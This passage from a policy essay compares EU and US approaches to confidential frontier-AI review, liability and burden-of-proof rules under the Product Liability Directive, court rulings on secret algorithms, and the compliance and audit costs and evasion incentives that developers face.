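Developers that have read the framework also have an advantage, because they can run the right tests early and plan their launches around the review. A newcomer may learn what officials want only after it has finished its model. Choosing trusted partners can distort other markets too, since a security company with early access to a strong model can improve its products before its rivals do.

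### What the public could still see

A confidential inspection regime could keep dangerous details secret and still publish its criteria, the models it has reviewed, the outcomes and how to appeal. The EU does this much better than the United States, but not well enough.

| Information | EU AI Act | White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Mostly public, though developers set some of their own limits | Secret |
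| Models reviewed | A public list of models with systemic risk, but no duty to list those inspected | Secret |
| Outcomes | No clear duty to publish | Secret |
| Appeals | The EU's Court of Justice | No published procedure |

The EU publishes its criteria in the Act, the Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, so a small company can read the same rules as OpenAI. Their weakness is that signatories of the code decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office could publish the standards it uses to judge those decisions and still keep its test questions private.

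Mishcon's *Article 52*, a law firm's copy of the text, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would show which models face the stricter duties, but not which have been inspected. Huxiu reported that the Commission didn't publish the full list of companies that received its first requests for information. In September, the Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Naming an unreleased model could harm its developer, so a regulator could wait until launch to say that it had reviewed the model.

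Article 101 requires the Commission to tell the AI Board about fines "as appropriate" but does not require it to tell the public. The implementing regulation lets companies mark business secrets in a decision, which suggests the Commission expects to publish some decisions in edited form. A statute should make publication compulsory. For each review, a short notice could give the model's version, the dates, the subjects examined and any changes the regulator required. It shouldn't give the model a pass or fail grade, because customers might mistake a pass on cyberattacks for a general guarantee of safety. If describing a fault would help attackers, the regulator could withhold the description until the developer had fixed the fault.

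The EU's rules are strongest on appeals. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A recital in the Act, as reproduced on the website Springlex, also gives developers procedural rights when the Commission orders other measures. But these protections mostly help developers. A business whose complaint led to formal proceedings can comment before the Commission closes the case without a fine, but a member of the public who suspects that inspectors were too lenient has no such right under the regulation.

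The White House could meet much of this standard without new legislation. It could publish an edited version of its framework, state the legal basis for it, and list each reviewed model when the model goes on sale. It could also give every developer the same right to written reasons and to challenge delays. If companies can't safely refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme, they need a way to appeal as much as they would in a compulsory one.

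## Liability and the burden of proof

An inspection may prevent harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone who gets hurt. To get compensation, the injured person usually has to sue and, in most legal systems, must prove the case. When the model is closed, the developer holds most of the evidence the injured person needs to do that.

### What an injured person has to show

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can combine two medicines, follows its advice and damages his kidneys. He has a copy of the conversation, and his doctors can say what injured him. He must also show that the developer was careless or that its product was defective, depending on the law. The company holds the best evidence, including its test results on medical questions, earlier complaints and any record that someone loosened a filter the week before. He may not be able to put his question to the same model, because the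 developer could have replaced it by the time he finds a lawyer.

People harmed by somebody else's use of a model have more trouble proving a claim than people harmed by their own use. A woman who loses her savings to a fraudster may suspect that AI wrote the messages, but she has no record of the fraudster's conversation with the model to show a court and doesn't know which developer to blame.

If the man's chatbot ran on an open-weight model, an expert could download the same version and ask it the question a thousand times. But the man would still lack the developer's internal records, so private weights explain only part of his difficulty in proving his case.

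### Certificates for open models

In a 2024 filing for Public Knowledge, Garcia and colleagues call for a higher standard for closed models, but the only liability scheme they describe in detail is for open ones. US courts have generally let software companies disclaim liability in their licences, which power tool makers usually can't do. Garcia and colleagues argue that AI developers should lose this privilege because their models increasingly control things that can injure people.

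Developers of open models could limit their liability by having the models tested and certified before release. The law would treat the developer of a certified model as having met its duty of care and would hold it to roughly the same liability as a traditional software company. Certification would be optional, but a developer that skipped it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm, even if it had been careful.

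Public Knowledge's filing proposes no liability rule specifically for closed developers. It proposes applying product liability principles to AI in general, with a safe harbour only for open models, so closed developers would presumably face ordinary product liability with no certificate to limit it. They would be worse off than certified open developers, as Public Knowledge intends.

Closed developers might be better off than uncertified open ones. Under ordinary product liability, a claimant would have to show that a closed developer's model was defective, whereas the scheme would make an uncertified open developer liable for any foreseeable harm. A university laboratory that published a model without a certificate could owe more in damages than a large company that sold the same model through an interface. Applying the same strict rule to all uncertified models, open or closed, would prevent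 this.

The scheme also does not change who has access to the evidence. Under strict liability, the man with damaged kidneys would not have to prove carelessness, but he would still have to show that the model caused his injury. Someone harmed by a certified open model might recover little even if their expert could show exactly what went wrong.

If closed developers could apply for certification, an examiner would have to look inside their companies, which would replace more of the missing scrutiny. The scheme as written gives closed developers no reason to allow this. Giving them the full safe harbour would leave more victims without compensation, but a certificate could instead count as evidence of care that a claimant may rebut. For open models, the certificate should cover only the version the examiner tested, not fine-tuned copies.

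### Making the developer disprove the harm

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) proposes a much harsher rule, under which the law would trace responsibility back to the people who chose the data, ranked the model's answers and set the safety thresholds. Singhal argues that a company hides these people when it says its model "went rogue".

The proposal for closed developers is one paragraph long. A developer that stays closed would be legally responsible "for every effect of its model that is reported", and would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its training and inference practices (how it builds and runs the model) with a public authority would instead be judged against a recognised standard. Singhal notes that California's SB 53 creates no new liability for harm.

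This rule deals with the missing evidence, because if the fraud victim named a model, its developer would have to search its records and show that the model hadn't written the messages. A company that runs its own interface can often do this, but an open-weight developer can't do it for copies that other people run. The burden, like the duty to log changes, therefore makes sense only for whoever runs the interface.

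This proposal uses "closed" in an unusual sense, because a company could keep its weights private and still escape the reversed burden of proof by registering. The rule would work mainly as a threat that pushes developers to give information to an authority, which may be its most useful feature. Singhal doesn't explain whether an open-weight developer with secret training methods would also have to register.

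However, the wording is far too broad. Anyone could report a harm, and the developer would be liable if the model caused it, even if nothing was wrong with the model. A patient who misread an accurate answer could make a claim. Some developers would also be unable to clear themselves, for example because they had deleted old conversations to protect users' privacy. Singhal accepts that the choice would slow development, but doesn't say who would write the standard or whether meeting it would be a complete defence.

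### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has chosen a middle course. The Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved by one day. The directive treats software as a product. Its recitals, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), confirm that this includes software people use through the cloud, so the directive covers models offered only through an interface.

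Claimants must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Developers can't exclude this liability in their terms of service.

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can require the developer to compile its records into a new document that is easy to understand. In the kidney case, the order might cover tests of the model on questions about medicines and the filters in use that day, but probably not the whole training set.

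Trade secrets don't automatically block disclosure. A judge can restrict who reads a document or attends a hearing, and can release a redacted transcript. The evidence then reaches the claimant's side and the court, but not the public.

The directive also lets claimants rely on presumptions, which the developer can rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
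| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

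The last presumption matters most for AI. According to the recitals, the claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or how its characteristics make the case hard to prove. But the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, a requirement legislators included to avoid reversing the burden of proof. The fraud victim would therefore lose under the directive without some evidence that the model was involved, whereas Singhal's rule would let her name a model and wait for its developer to disprove her claim.

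Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has. If a company routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, it may have nothing to hand over. The directive contains no general duty to keep logs, so its disclosure rules depend on record-keeping duties in other laws. The recitals allow a court to presume a defect when a product lacks the logging that such a law requires.

The choice of defendant also affects what evidence the man can get. If his chatbot was an app built on another company's model, the app maker may know nothing about how the developer tested that model. He can sue both companies, because the directive treats the model as a component of the app. If he sues only the app maker, his access to the developer's documents depends on national law.

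### Which models and harms count

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion probably applies to Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, but someone injured by the original model might have no one to claim against under the directive.

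Commercial open-weight developers are less likely to escape liability. DeepSeek, for example, sells access to its models, so a court could decide that publishing the weights is part of its business. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, and a model with secret training code may not fit that description. DeepSeek could therefore be exempt from the AI Act's documentation duties and still have to compensate an injured user. This result is sensible because a business can insure itself and spread the cost of claims over its customers, which a volunteer usually can't do.

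Another rule is harder on closed developers, although it doesn't mention them. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. A closed developer that runs its own model clearly has control. An open-weight developer can publish an update but can't make anyone install it, so courts will have to decide how long its control lasts.

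The AI Act's exemption for open models may also leave victims with one fewer party to sue. The Product Liability Directive makes an overseas manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable alongside it. Exempt open developers don't have to appoint a representative, so an injured person might have to sue a company in China or the United States.

The directive covers only certain harms: death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of last summer's breach. Financial loss alone doesn't count, so the fraud victim could not recover her savings even if she could identify the right model. Discrimination and breaches of privacy alone don't count either.

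The directive doesn't settle whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a product defect. Under its recitals, information isn't a product, so a developer might argue that the chatbot's answer about medicines was information, like a mistake in an e-book. The man could reply that the defect was in the software that produced the answer. His reply seems stronger, because a chatbot's behaviour depends on its design and safeguards.

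### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of these gaps. It dealt with fault-based claims under national law, which can cover harms that product liability leaves out. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful result. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

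Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission had already announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally did so in October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents have reopened the argument over liability. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. This would go further than the Product Liability Directive, under which a developer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the model on the EU market or into service there.

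Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But while the Act lets regulators fine developers, it doesn't compensate people harmed by them. Not everyone on the centre-right agrees with Kokalari. In Jahangir's (2026) interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Axel Voss, who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, among the members pointing to gaps in the law.

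According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Liability would depend on what a model can do, so the framework could apply to developers of both open and closed models.

### Progress in the member states

Each EU country has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many were far behind in late summer. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. The other five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

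Germany has since caught up. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that the bill had passed that week. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is almost certain to be late. Its government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

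In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't create a disclosure power that parliament hasn't enacted. For a while, a court in Hungary could order a developer to disclose a closed model's test results, while courts elsewhere applied older, weaker rules to the same model.

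National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants but may conflict with the directive. Finland also won't let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product. Germany keeps that defence for most products. The defence could become important for AI, because developers often say that a model's behaviour surprised them. However, the directive's recitals weigh against this argument, since they hold a manufacturer responsible for designing a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

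Gleiss Lutz's *Product Liability / Product Compliance* describes trade secrets as an exception to disclosure under the German act. If German courts treated this as a blanket exception, they would defeat the directive's scheme, which lets judges order disclosure while protecting the secret. The act requires appeal courts to publish their final product liability rulings. This gives the public some access to what a case uncovers, although companies can avoid a ruling by settling.

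### When better proof changes a developer's decision

Liability can also prevent harm if developers expect to pay for the harm their models cause. Suppose a closed model causes €10 million of harm a year, and a precaution costing €3 million a year would halve it. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents €5 million of harm a year.

If victims can prove only 20% of cases, the developer pays out €2 million a year without the precaution and €1 million with it. The precaution costs €3 million and saves only €1 million, so a company that looked only at its costs wouldn't take it. If victims can prove 70% of cases, the precaution cuts payouts from €7 million to €3.5 million. That saves more than the precaution costs, so the developer takes it. The developer breaks even when victims can prove 60% of cases.

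If only one victim in five can prove a case, courts could correct developers' incentives without better evidence by awarding that victim five times the damages, but the other four would still get nothing.

Reversing the burden of proof would help nearly all genuine victims. Claims for harm that the model didn't cause would also succeed if the developer couldn't disprove them. Suppose these false claims cost €6 million a year and all concern medical advice. The €3 million precaution still pays for itself, because it saves €5 million in genuine claims.

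The trouble comes when the developer considers its overall profit. Suppose the model earns €12 million a year before these costs. After €3 million for the precaution, €5 million in genuine claims and €6 million in false ones, the developer loses €2 million. If it makes the model refuse every medical question, it gives up €4 million of income but avoids all the false claims and €1 million of genuine ones. It then makes €1 million.

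Customers would lose a service they were paying €4 million for, to prevent €1 million of harm. Without the false claims, the developer would have kept answering medical questions. In general, a reversed burden over-deters when a measure costs more than the real harm it prevents but less than that harm plus the false claims it avoids.

| Rule | Genuine cases that succeed | False claims paid | Takes the €3 million precaution? | Refuses medical questions? |
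|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim must prove everything | 20% | None | No | No |
| Presumption once a defect looks likely | 70% | €1 million | Yes | No |
| Developer must disprove every claim | 100% | €6 million | Yes | Yes |

The middle row resembles the Product Liability Directive, but nobody knows yet what share of genuine AI cases will succeed under it. If the share were 50%, the developer in this example would still skip the precaution.

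The cost of false claims depends largely on the developer's records. A company that can look up a conversation can quickly show that its model never gave the alleged advice. A legislature could therefore reverse the burden of proof only for facts that the operator of the interface is best placed to record: whether the model produced a particular answer, which version was running and which filters were on. The claimant would still have to prove the injury and a likely link to the model. An operator that had deleted the records would lose on those facts.

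Such a rule would encourage companies to keep private conversations for longer, so the law would need to limit how long they kept them and who could read them. A three-year limit would match the time the directive gives people to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but some people would find out only after the conversations had been deleted.

### Secret algorithms in court

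Judges have already weighed commercial secrecy against a person's right to check a decision about them. The best-known cases involve software simpler than today's AI models and concern prison, employment and credit, which product liability law mostly doesn't cover.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The sentencing judge had consulted a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Its maker treated the scoring method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't test whether the score was scientifically valid.

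Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the program's inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the score alone hadn't decided the sentence. The court required future reports to carry written warnings, including one that the method was secret. The warnings were meant to make judges careful, but they didn't help defendants find an error such as the program giving one input too much weight, which can't be found by checking the inputs.

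Houston's school district rated teachers partly on scores that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers whose scores were low. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the district didn't check the scores itself. A federal court held that the teachers could take their due-process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

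The court didn't order SAS to publish anything. It suggested that the right remedy would be to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. She asked how the company had reached that result, relying on her right under EU data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

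The Court ruled that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, how it had actually used her personal data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see. A national law couldn't automatically rule out access to trade secrets.

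For AI, this is the most useful of the three rulings, because it doesn't let the holder of the secret decide whether secrecy takes priority. It applies only to automated decisions that seriously affect someone and use their personal data, so it wouldn't help the man who took bad medical advice. But a bank that used a closed model to refuse loans would have to explain its refusals. It could test whether changing an applicant's income changed the model's answer, provided the developer still offered the version that made the decision. Banks would therefore have good reason to insist on access to old versions before buying a closed model.

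## What the duties cost and how developers respond

Keeping old model versions available, writing reports and admitting auditors all cost money. Published estimates of these costs differ widely, partly because they cover different things and partly because many come from people who want either more regulation or less. The total also depends on how developers respond, since they may change what they build, where they sell and what they publish.

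### Staff and documents

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The nonprofit published it during the negotiations over the AI Act and wanted stricter rules than those proposed. The paper estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under discussion.

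| Cost per model | Trained with 10^24 operations | Trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra testing by the developer's staff | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| Outside testing | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1.4 million |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The first row assumes five additional people working for three months or more on San Francisco salaries. The second row is closer to a guess. The analysts borrowed figures from other regulated industries because academics and nonprofits were doing most outside testing below commercial prices.

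The percentages look small partly because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million. Compliance would be roughly 1.5% of that, which is still affordable. But if training costs fall in proportion to computing power, the smaller model would cost about $1 million to train, roughly as much as compliance. The Future Society also assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, which few small laboratories could afford.

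Critics of the AI Act often use higher figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeat estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000, or 17% of the cost of an AI system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before legislators added rules for general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI or DeepSeek would pay.

In the United States, the Commerce Department under President Biden proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. The department expected the reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. That would cost each company about $33,000 a year at $100 an hour, the rate California's economists assume for a lawyer. Rinehart (2025), of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, collects the objections in *How much might AI legislation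 cost in the US?* Three business groups called the department's estimate far too low, and the head of a crypto-payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

Rinehart also used three chatbots to estimate the hours needed in the first year, got answers between 280 and 1,140, and concluded that officials probably underestimate such costs. But a chatbot's guess isn't evidence of what companies spend. Rinehart also cites a more informative 2018 review, in which government auditors found one official paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because officials make such large errors in both directions, a law should require officials to publish the actual costs after the first year.

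### The price of testing and audits

Running standard tests is cheap for a large developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, reports that one research project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests. A single run is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeds 60% of the time on one attempt may succeed on all eight of its attempts only 25% of the time. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000.

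That is little compared with the $50 million to $100 million it takes to train a leading model, but it is more than many universities or newsrooms can spend. The article promotes a shared format for test results and correctly points out that evaluators waste money by repeating each other's work. A legislature could also require developers to give vetted researchers free or discounted use of their interfaces. The developer would pay only for the computing, and the public would benefit from checks that many researchers cannot currently afford to run.

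Specialised tests cost much more. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a realistic test of hacking ability would need unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, and the tester would have to replace each flaw once the software's maker fixed it. EquiStamp would earn money from building the test, but the alternative one AI company suggested, letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet, would be dangerous.

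There is no standard price for a full audit of a frontier developer. As a rough guide to the labour involved, Apollo Research's work at OpenAI took six people four months, which adds up to two years of work. At the salary of about €425,000 that The Future Society assumed for a senior safety researcher, that would cost about €850,000 before overheads. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest $1 billion or more in their partnership, but that figure doesn't indicate the price of an audit because it covers building a business as well as examining models. The developer's own staff also have to answer questions and find documents. METR thanked employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for "substantial effort" on its risk report in early 2026.

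*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors could face legal costs too, because a developer could sue over an honest finding that hurt its share price. Auditors have far less money than developers, so they might refuse to examine the riskiest models. Legal protection for auditors who follow accepted standards would make audits cheaper, but it should not leave injured people with nobody to sue.

The public pays for some oversight as well. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (January 2026) estimated that a proposed state commission for frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. The office had no evident stake in the proposal, so its figure is more credible than most.

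### Delay, leaks and legal risk

Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than the paperwork. Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a year to a developer's sales. Waiting 30 days for an audit would cost the developer about $82 million in sales, more than 50 times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of complying with the whole European draft. The developer can shorten the wait by admitting auditors earlier, and Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing during training.

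The loss is also smaller if competitors have to wait, because customers then have no newer model to switch to. If only closed models had to wait, their open-weight rivals would benefit. A 30-day wait would use up a quarter of the four-month lead that Mozilla estimates.

The harm from a leaked secret depends on how soon competitors would have discovered it anyway. If they would have worked out a training method in four months, the developer loses a four-month lead, not everything it spent on the research. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. This would reduce leaks, but it would also shrink the small supply of experts.

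Disclosure can also create security risks. Zingg and colleagues found that attackers can use details of a model's training data and methods to attack it more successfully. Filing these details confidentially with the regulator avoids most of this risk, but it makes the regulator's computers a target.

Developers face more legal risk when state laws differ. A developer covered by both California's and New York's laws has to design its incident procedures around New York's 72-hour deadline. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), that deadline uses a "reasonable belief" standard, so lawyers may have to decide quickly whether an unclear event counts as an incident. New York's regulators can also write more rules, which makes compliance costs harder to predict. Liability rules can do more harm if they reverse the burden of proof and developers respond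 by withdrawing useful services.

### Why fixed costs favour large companies

Many of these costs hardly change with the size of the company. In The Future Society's figures, investment rises 33-fold from the smaller model to the larger one, while compliance costs rise less than twofold. If a set of duties costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 billion and 10% for a firm with sales of $50 million. The smaller firm might have to dismiss part of its research team to cover the cost.

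A legislature can spread the burden in several ways. The table applies each to the same two firms.

| Rule | $10 billion firm pays | $50 million firm pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties for everyone | $5 million (0.05%) | $5 million (10%) | Drives out small developers |
| Exemption below $500 million in revenue | $5 million (0.05%) | Nothing | Misses a small firm with a dangerous model |
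| Audits funded by a levy on revenue | $9.95 million (0.1%) | $50,000 (0.1%) | Doesn't cover the small firm's own staff time |
| A narrower audit, at a tenth of the cost, for less capable models | $5 million (0.05%) | $500,000 (1%) | Somebody has to measure capability first |

An exemption also creates a jump in costs at the threshold. A firm whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would owe $5 million. Phasing in the duties over two or three years would make the increase more gradual.

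The computing power used to train a model was once a fair indicator of its developer's wealth. In early 2025 fewer than ten developers had trained models with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds*. By April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25, which now covers companies with much smaller budgets. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law every year, which gives legislators a regular chance to adjust the law if it starts to cover smaller companies in the same way.

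Of the four rules, the levy combined with narrower audits for less capable models looks best. It covers small developers of dangerous models without charging them as much as Google. A government could start by requiring an audit before it buys AI for health care or defence, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests. This can only be a first step, because developers that don't want to sell to the government would avoid the requirement.

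### Whether an exemption encourages openness

Public Knowledge wants the law to reward developers who open their models. An exemption would reward them only if it saved them more than they lost by publishing the weights.

Escaping the duties almost certainly wouldn't make it worthwhile for a leading laboratory to publish its model. Even if a firm with $10 billion in sales avoided the entire $5 million cost, it would gain only if publishing otherwise reduced its annual profit by less than $5 million. Losing 1% of its customers to cloud companies that sold access to the same model could cost it $100 million in sales.

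The $50 million firm has more reason to publish. If it earns its money from technical support or from adapting models for clients, other companies' use of the weights may cost it little and even bring in business. Saving 10% of revenue could then be enough to persuade it to publish. But if the firm's only product is paid access to one model, publishing could destroy the business. The incentive works best for small developers whose income doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. If a revenue threshold already excuses them from the duties, though, they gain nothing from the exemption.

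The EU's version offers even less. It mainly saves developers the cost of documentation, which The Future Society put at €360,000 combined with quality management. Developers of models above the 10^25 threshold normally can't use it.

The American bill H.R. 8094 has no such upper limit, but under its most likely reading, a developer would also have to publish its training data or a full account of it. Publication could expose the developer to lawsuits, and Zingg and colleagues point out that owners of high-quality private data are unlikely to let a developer publish it. A developer might therefore have to train on worse data to qualify.

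The EU exemption has applied since August 2025, but there is still no good evidence that it has led any developer to publish weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were already publishing theirs before it applied. Meta could apparently qualify for the exemption by changing Llama 4's licence, but it has until August 2027 to comply and may not have had to decide yet.

The most suggestive case is Mistral, which is based in France. It kept its flagship model private in mid-2025, but Zingg and colleagues list its later Mistral Large 3 as open-weight. The timing fits the theory, but Mistral had published the weights of other models long before the exemption applied, and it has commercial reasons to do so. A proper test would compare releases just below 10^25 operations, the threshold above which open models no longer qualify for the exemption, with releases just above it.

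### Other ways to respond

*Red Teaming AI Policy* examines how companies might follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. High compliance costs give a company a reason to escape the duties, but heavy fines discourage it from openly breaking the law, so its remaining option is to exploit gaps in the wording.

Developers could exploit the exemption for open models by publishing late. A developer could sell a model through its interface for a year and publish the weights once a better model had replaced it. Outsiders could then examine the old model, but they would have had no such access while millions of people were using it. A statute should therefore start the exemption on the day the developer publishes the weights and leave earlier obligations in place. Otherwise a developer could also rush to release weights to escape an investigation. Calling a model open when its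 licence doesn't qualify would be easier than either of these tactics, but also easier to detect.

Developers can also avoid a compute threshold by starting from a model below it and adding a great deal of fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds* proposes covering a model once fine-tuning exceeds 15% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, this much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, so the rule would mostly affect large organisations. The EU's threshold for modifications by another company is higher, at a third of the original compute. A 15% rule would catch more evasion, but for small models it could also cover cheap and harmless changes.

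If duties begin at release, a developer can avoid them by keeping its model internal. The model would then have no customers who could demand an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company that doesn't prioritise releasing products.

Leaving a market makes sense only when complying costs more than the market is worth. Suppose each of the two firms earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe. The larger would give up $2 billion in sales to save $5 million in compliance costs, so its threats to leave aren't very believable, though it may well release products later there than elsewhere. The smaller would give up $10 million in sales, and leaving would save it money if its profit on those sales were below $5 million. Meta's licence for Llama 4 already bars companies based in the EU from using the model, but compliance costs may not be the reason. California's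 Legislative Analyst's Office thought companies might change their research or investment plans in response to a new commission, but called the outcome uncertain.

Developers can also respond less visibly, by disclosing less than before. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so the state can enforce each precise promise they make. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise less. To limit this, legislators can specify the questions a framework must answer, in addition to punishing companies that break their promises.

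### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The most dramatic figures in debates about regulation and innovation concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies use personal data.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, which suggests some of the missing apps would have been valuable. Their economic model implies that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

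In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the study had mistaken Google's removal of outdated apps for an effect of the law. Google's first big round of removals began at about the same time, and many apps had disappeared more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which served the same European users, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the period before the law and another tenth afterwards.

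The comparison with Apple is hard to rebut, so the one-third figure is a poor measure of what regulation costs. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The developers gave these explanations themselves, but the survey couldn't reach those who had left the business.

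Studies of venture capital compare Europe with places the GDPR affected less. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* found that European start-ups made fewer deals and raised less money than those elsewhere after the law took effect, especially if they were new or relied on data. A press release from the advocacy group DCI put the fall at 26.1% for monthly deals and 33.8% for the average amount raised per deal. Competition Policy International published a figure of 22.2% for deals with foreign investors.

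A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, uses a stricter method, comparing industries that rely heavily on data with those that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. This controls for any general slump in European investment, which would affect both kinds of industry. In data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the other industries. ITIF (2025), summarising an earlier version of the study based on nearly 100,000 deals, reported a similar fall of 21% in deals led by American investors.

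The investment results are more convincing than the app figures, but some of the money may have gone to American start-ups instead. A 19% fall in certain European deals therefore doesn't mean 19% less innovation worldwide.

Neither set of findings applies directly to frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost every business that handles Europeans' data, including one-person app makers, and it reduced many companies' advertising income. The duties discussed here would cover a few dozen developers at most and wouldn't stop them from selling anything. The studies give good reason not to apply those duties to start-ups, but they are weak evidence that Google or OpenAI would invent less.

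### What financial audits cost

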